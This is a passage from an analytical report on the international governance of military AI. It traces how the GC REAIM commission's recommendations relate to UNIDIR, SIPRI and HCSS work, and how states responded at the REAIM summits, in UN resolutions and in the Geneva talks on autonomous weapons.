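The nuclear recommendation is the boldest, but its wording is inconsistent. The commissioners call for a legally binding commitment but then accept "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", even though a government can usually withdraw a policy declaration at will. They also count Russia among five nuclear powers that have already made such commitments, but they cite only a joint paper by France, Britain and the United States and a report on an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, neither of which covers Russia.

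The five recommendations don't include a ban on autonomous weapons, although Russell and O'Connell had each argued for one in print. Michael Horowitz, a commissioner on the drafting committee, had co-written several papers on confidence-building measures for AI. The report doesn't explain why it leaves out a ban, but the commissioners were chosen for their range of views and may have been unable to agree on one.

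Beyond the headline recommendations, the commissioners tried to work out which uses of AI most need rules. They rated each on four points: how far it differs from civilian use, how much harm a failure could cause, how heavily it relies on machine learning, and how easily an error could spread to other systems. Military medicine scored high on possible harm but came out as a lower priority because civilian hospitals face much the same problems. Four areas came out on top:

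- command, control and communications
- intelligence and surveillance
- weapons and the vehicles or aircraft that carry them
- cyber and information operations

The ratings summarize the expert opinions members gave at meetings and during drafting, and are not measurements. A ministry with few specialists could still use them to set priorities, beginning with software that recommends targets and leaving recruitment software for later.

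The commissioners propose a binding international agreement to prevent incidents involving military AI. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met. The commissioners think it worked because it dealt with one specific way an unwanted war could start. An AI version would be harder to write because, while captains can see each other's ships, neither side can easily see what software the other is running or whether software caused an accident.

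### What reappears from the notes

The UNIDIR researchers' work shows most clearly in the advice on national strategies. In their note on tactical governance, Persi Paoli and Afina tell policymakers to "adapt existing, or develop new as required" doctrines, operating procedures, tactics, logbooks and reviews. The commissioners recommend the same in almost the same words and list the items in the same order. They then single out rules of engagement as a way to keep accountability clear, as the note does in its next recommendation.

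Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The commissioners' footnote here cites the *Nuts and Bolts* note, so they may have got the wording from either text. They also cite the tactical governance note on updating rules of engagement and on deciding when software updates can no longer keep a system fit for use. But their advice to armed forces on disposal leaves out the warning about selling or donating old AI.

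The commissioners cite Boulanin's note in three places in the report, on reporting incidents, on retesting systems that continue to learn after deployment, and on national strategies and testing standards. Many other experts also recommend these safeguards for generative AI, and the commissioners may have cited the note to support views they already held. The evidence for Boulanin's influence is therefore weaker than the evidence for Persi Paoli and Afina's.

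Besides the notes, the report drew on other research by the experts and their institutes. The commissioners cite three sources for the idea of responsibility by design, including Afina's research at the University of Essex on the law of war and the development of AI for targeting. More than a dozen footnotes refer to UNIDIR publications, and a handful to SIPRI's, including a 2020 study of AI and nuclear risk by Boulanin and colleagues. Membership of the advisory group probably helped bring this work to the drafters' attention, but much of it was freely available online and they might well have used it anyway.

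### Romansky's paper for the EU consortium

HCSS also contributed to a publication series connected with SIPRI. While coordinating the commission, Romansky wrote *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The consortium consists of six institutes, including SIPRI, which the EU funds to coordinate a wider network of European think tanks. The paper came out in May 2025, the same month as the note on tactical governance, and SIPRI hosts it on its website.

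Romansky argues that talks on military AI are deadlocked. He attributes this partly to fast-changing technology and rivalry between states, which the norms paper with Sweijs had already described. Romansky adds that the opacity of AI encourages secrecy, which makes it hard for states to judge each other's strength, and that the talks get stuck on definitions because the participants have no agreed goal.

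Confidence-building measures, an idea from the Cold War, are a modest step that states can take without first settling these disputes. Drawing partly on work by Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, Romansky distinguishes measures that address capabilities, such as exchanging data and verifying agreements, from those that address behaviour, such as crisis hotlines and regular dialogue. Even an unfinished negotiation can help, because it gives rivals a way to talk.

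Romansky's own contribution draws lessons from the EU's 2024 AI Act. Romansky argues that negotiators on military AI should follow its example by turning broad principles into practical requirements, concentrating on risks, involving industry and civil society, and investing in an oversight body that collects and shares information. Romansky also wants the EU and smaller European states to play a larger part in the global talks and to bring their civilian and military policies closer together.

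The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but Romansky argues that the Act is still relevant because armed forces buy a lot of civilian AI, and even the systems they build themselves rely on the same techniques. This is a good reason to borrow methods of testing and documentation, but not to expect them to work unchanged. GC REAIM warns that standard civilian documents describing a model and its data are insufficient for military use, where information may be secret and an enemy may try to deceive the system.

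Enforcement is a bigger obstacle, because EU members share courts and institutions that can make a company comply and military rivals do not. Romansky's lessons are therefore more convincing on how to organise talks than on how to make states keep their promises. The commissioners refer readers to the paper for further ideas on confidence-building measures, so HCSS's work for the consortium fed back into the report Romansky was drafting.

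HCSS, Clingendael and the Asser Institute all belong to the consortium's wider network. Membership links the three Dutch institutes to SIPRI and to one another, but does not by itself show that they have done joint research. Romansky's paper is firmer evidence, though Romansky wrote it alone rather than with SIPRI's researchers.

SIPRI paid HCSS less than €10,000 in 2025. The payment could have been for the paper, but the amount would fit a talk or another small job equally well.

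## The REAIM summits and the United Nations: joint and separate contributions

The governments that GC REAIM set out to advise hold their own talks at the REAIM summits and the United Nations. Each summit ended with a legally non-binding document that states could endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the support for each document.

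| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 | No | No |

Fewer than half of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit had endorsed the document three weeks later. A few more may have signed since.

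### At the summits

HCSS ran a session on algorithmic warfare at the first REAIM summit, and the Asser Institute and SIPRI contributed panels to the summit series. Institutes can appear on the same programme without cooperating, so these sessions provide little evidence about the ties between them.

HCSS could influence the Seoul Blueprint for Action through GC REAIM. The commission's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the UN in 2025, says that it contributed to the Blueprint. UNIDIR could influence the document through regional consultations in the first half of 2024, held in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that South Korea distilled the views from these meetings into the Blueprint. Neither paper identifies particular passages, so it is impossible to tell whether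 HCSS or UNIDIR had more influence.

At A Coruña, UNIDIR led discussions on putting principles into practice and, with the UN human rights office, launched a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI. Microsoft, Hitachi America and a Japanese defence technology foundation collaborated on the framework, and UNIDIR discussed the subject privately with industry. UNIDIR (2026) describes itself as an adviser to all three host governments since well before 2023, which is consistent with the work they gave it. In the same account, UNIDIR mentions its experts' contributions to GC REAIM but no event with HCSS.

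### UNIDIR's regional consultations

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened another five consultations in 2025 to prepare for the third summit. UNIDIR facilitated them, and South Korea and Spain paid for the resulting study. The Dutch government is among the general funders of the UNIDIR programme that did the work.

- Seoul, 20–21 May, for Asia and the Pacific
- Geneva and online, 5 June, for Europe and North America
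- Islamabad, 17–18 June, for West Asia and the Middle East
- Nairobi, 27–28 August, for Africa
- New York and online, 8–9 December, for Latin America and the Caribbean

Governments reported progress since 2024, mostly in national strategies, procurement and legal review. They shared concerns, including compliance with international law and the need to turn principles into practice, but their priorities varied with their security problems and technical means. The Latin American meeting, for instance, also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because the region's armed forces often handle these. Participants everywhere worried about armed groups acquiring AI and about escalation between nuclear powers.

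Each consultation included an exercise that used a fictional scenario. Participants considered which assurances a ministry should demand before buying electronic warfare equipment, swarms of surveillance drones or decision-support software, and how to respond if something went wrong in use. The exercises produced data on priorities for each type of system, which is more useful to procurement officers than further statements of principle.

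The consultations also showed that many states preferred the UN for negotiations between governments, and that participants wanted REAIM to avoid competing with it.

As secretariat, HCSS helped the commissioners agree on a text about what governments ought to do, whereas UNIDIR asked governments what they already thought and did, without requiring them to agree. A commission can therefore propose measures that states don't want, such as a binding rule on nuclear weapons, while a facilitator learns in advance which proposals will fail. Yasmin Afina attended all five consultations and wrote the report, Giacomo Persi Paoli reviewed it, and both had advised the commission. The two processes would have complemented each other well, but the last consultation took place more than two months after the commission published its recommendations, too late to test them on governments first.

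### Submissions to the Secretary-General

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, in 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored it. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to invite contributions from researchers, companies and civil society. UNIDIR published a briefing note to help states prepare their replies.

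GC REAIM and UNIDIR each submitted a paper. Thompson Chengeta, a commissioner, wrote the first draft of GC REAIM's, and other commissioners, the experts and HCSS's secretariat added ideas, edits and wording. Six UNIDIR researchers wrote the institute's paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Persi Paoli and Afina, who led the writing, are also members of GC REAIM's advisory group and may have commented on the commission's paper.

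The papers describe much the same benefits and dangers. According to both, AI could speed up analysis and help armed forces spare civilians, but could also cause accidental escalation, reach armed groups and make it harder to determine who is responsible for an unlawful attack. Both recommend confidence-building measures and safeguards throughout a system's life.

The two papers differ most in how developed their ideas are. GC REAIM was still arguing over its final report and said that its paper contained no concrete proposals. The paper listed ideas under discussion, including a body to guide testing and an early version of the incidents agreement that the final report proposes. UNIDIR offered a road map of ten steps, one global, two regional and seven for individual states. The global step is to set up a process under the UN through which governments could agree on core principles, develop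 these into voluntary norms, exchange information about exercises and accidents, and train countries with less expertise.

UNIDIR has an interest in a UN process, since it is a UN institute and would probably help to run one. Its argument is still reasonable, because specialist bodies each deal with a narrow subject, such as autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and uses of AI that fall between them get no attention.

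GC REAIM went further than UNIDIR on nuclear weapons. Some of its members described putting AI into their command and control as a red line, while none of UNIDIR's ten steps is about nuclear weapons. Perhaps UNIDIR's researchers judged that a road map for all states should not include a proposal the nuclear powers would reject.

The two papers also classify military AI differently. GC REAIM sorts it by what the software does, separating warfighting and intelligence from logistics and training. UNIDIR sorts it by whether soldiers are fighting a war, using force short of war, supporting the police or helping after a disaster. An image-recognition program could be used in all four situations, and different law would apply in each. UNIDIR's approach suits countries whose armies mostly do police work, while GC REAIM's is better for deciding which software to regulate first.

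The Asser Institute also contributed to a joint submission with academics from Queen Mary University of London, the University of Southern Denmark and Utrecht University. It appears in the annexes of the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The submission is about decision-support systems in targeting, which DILEMA's researchers had been urging diplomats to discuss since 2023. Like those researchers, the academics doubt that having a person review a system's output guarantees real control.

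The submission connects the Asser Institute with two of the other institutes. It recommends GC REAIM, alongside the First Committee, as a place to discuss these systems. It also cites an unpublished SIPRI paper by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun that compares autonomous weapons with decision-support software, and notes that the academics had a draft on file. Researchers do not usually share unfinished work with strangers, so this is decent evidence of regular contact between the academics and SIPRI.

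The annexes do not list SIPRI, Clingendael or TNO as contributors, and HCSS took part only through the commission. The annexes include only replies received by 11 April 2025. Later replies were posted online separately, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

These papers may not have mattered much. The Secretary-General's summary covers only states' submissions, and the institutes' texts are in an annex. António Guterres did conclude that states should work towards a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI, much as UNIDIR had proposed. But most of the states that replied also wanted more dialogue, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year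 earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments' positions are less developed on military AI more broadly, which would also explain why UNIDIR thought they needed a briefing note.

### New York, October 2025

South Korea launched GC REAIM's final report at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. On 16 October, GC REAIM discussed it with diplomats at a side event of the First Committee. The Dutch government, members of the commission and HCSS hosted the event. Sofia Romansky of HCSS presented the report, and commissioner Michael Horowitz and Persi Paoli of UNIDIR commented on it.

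This is the clearest case at the UN of HCSS and UNIDIR working together in public. Persi Paoli praised the report for clarifying the subject and for suggesting many steps that states could take domestically. He had advised the commission, so his assessment was not independent.

The opening speakers were Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, and the Dutch and South Korean disarmament ambassadors, Robert in den Bosch and Si-jin Song. Nakamitsu highlighted the report's call for a binding rule on nuclear weapons and its proposal for a permanent dialogue. She also said the report draws a red line against AI that selects and engages targets autonomously, but none of its five core recommendations goes that far.

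### What states took up

The summit in A Coruña was the first chance to apply that measure. RSIS researchers Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compared the Pathways to Action with the commission's report. They found that the Pathways included the report's three guiding principles and its core recommendations on law and ethics and on national policies to guarantee human responsibility. States left out the other three core recommendations: the binding agreement on nuclear weapons, the permanent dialogue and the central network of experts.

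The overlap is weaker evidence of the commission's influence than it looks, because states had endorsed international law and human responsibility at earlier summits and would very likely have done so again without the commission. Only the three missing items would have required states to do something new together.

Harjani and Liu are not surprised by the omissions. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu think the dialogue and the network were left out because states are wary of paying for new institutions. UNIDIR's consultations suggest another reason for leaving out the dialogue. The commission wanted it to start from a yearly REAIM meeting, but many governments would rather talk at the UN.

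Harjani and Liu reject the idea that the UN drew support away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves. Their sponsorship shows that the two countries did not intend this, but other governments could still have decided that one forum was enough. The United States, however, had evidently turned against the project in both forums. It endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, but then voted against the second UN resolution and did not endorse the A Coruña document.

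The Dutch government has continued to pursue a dialogue, now at the UN. It and South Korea sponsored the follow-up resolution, 80/58, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to researchers and companies as well as states. Bruun and colleagues think states chose Geneva because a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has built up expertise there.

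Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count the UN discussions as a new forum for work on international norms. All six institutes could take part. UNIDIR scheduled its own conference on AI, security and ethics for 18 and 19 June, directly after the exchanges, so that delegates could stay for it.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution, with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). This is the closest states have come to the permanent dialogue they left out at A Coruña. But a vote for more talks commits a government to very little, so the 171 votes don't mean that four times as many states would accept the Pathways to Action.

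UNIDIR has meanwhile been building something close to the missing network. In the summer of 2026 it set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, and in October it announced a forum within the centre where people from every relevant sector would work on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, as saying that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped fund the centre. Their shared support is a considerable achievement, since GC REAIM had no member with a Russian affiliation and neither the United States nor China signed the last summit document. However, Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, and nothing indicates that the commission's recommendation prompted it.

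### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons have run separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2024, In den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who spoke at HCSS's side event, chaired the expert group drafting elements of a possible agreement. Support grew for the draft's two-part approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with the law of war and restrict the rest. In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text by consensus, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

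On 21 November a review conference of the convention committed governments to developing rules by 2028, AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that it leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Guterres had urged the delegates to move towards a binding treaty with clear prohibitions. The conference did decide to start writing rules after more than ten years of discussion, so the critics' view in the headline of Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) is too harsh. However, the group works by consensus, so a single state can still block the result.

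SIPRI has worked on these talks more directly than HCSS has. Its researchers have published studies of the two-part approach and of the options for a multilateral policy, and in March 2026 it held an event at the talks on how armed forces buy military AI. Procurement is a sensible subject to raise there because, regardless of what diplomats decide by 2028, a ministry can refuse to buy a weapon if its maker won't explain how it identifies targets.

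In den Bosch put "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the talks' draft text to bridge a dispute over how closely a person must supervise a weapon. GC REAIM called for "context-appropriate human judgement" in its UN submission, and the Asser Institute and its partners used similar words in theirs. The wording was current in Geneva by then, so the overlap shows that everyone was reading the same drafts, but not who influenced whom. The dispute was still unsettled in 2025, when Austria and Pakistan held that the law of war already requires such control, while the United States regarded it only as useful guidance.
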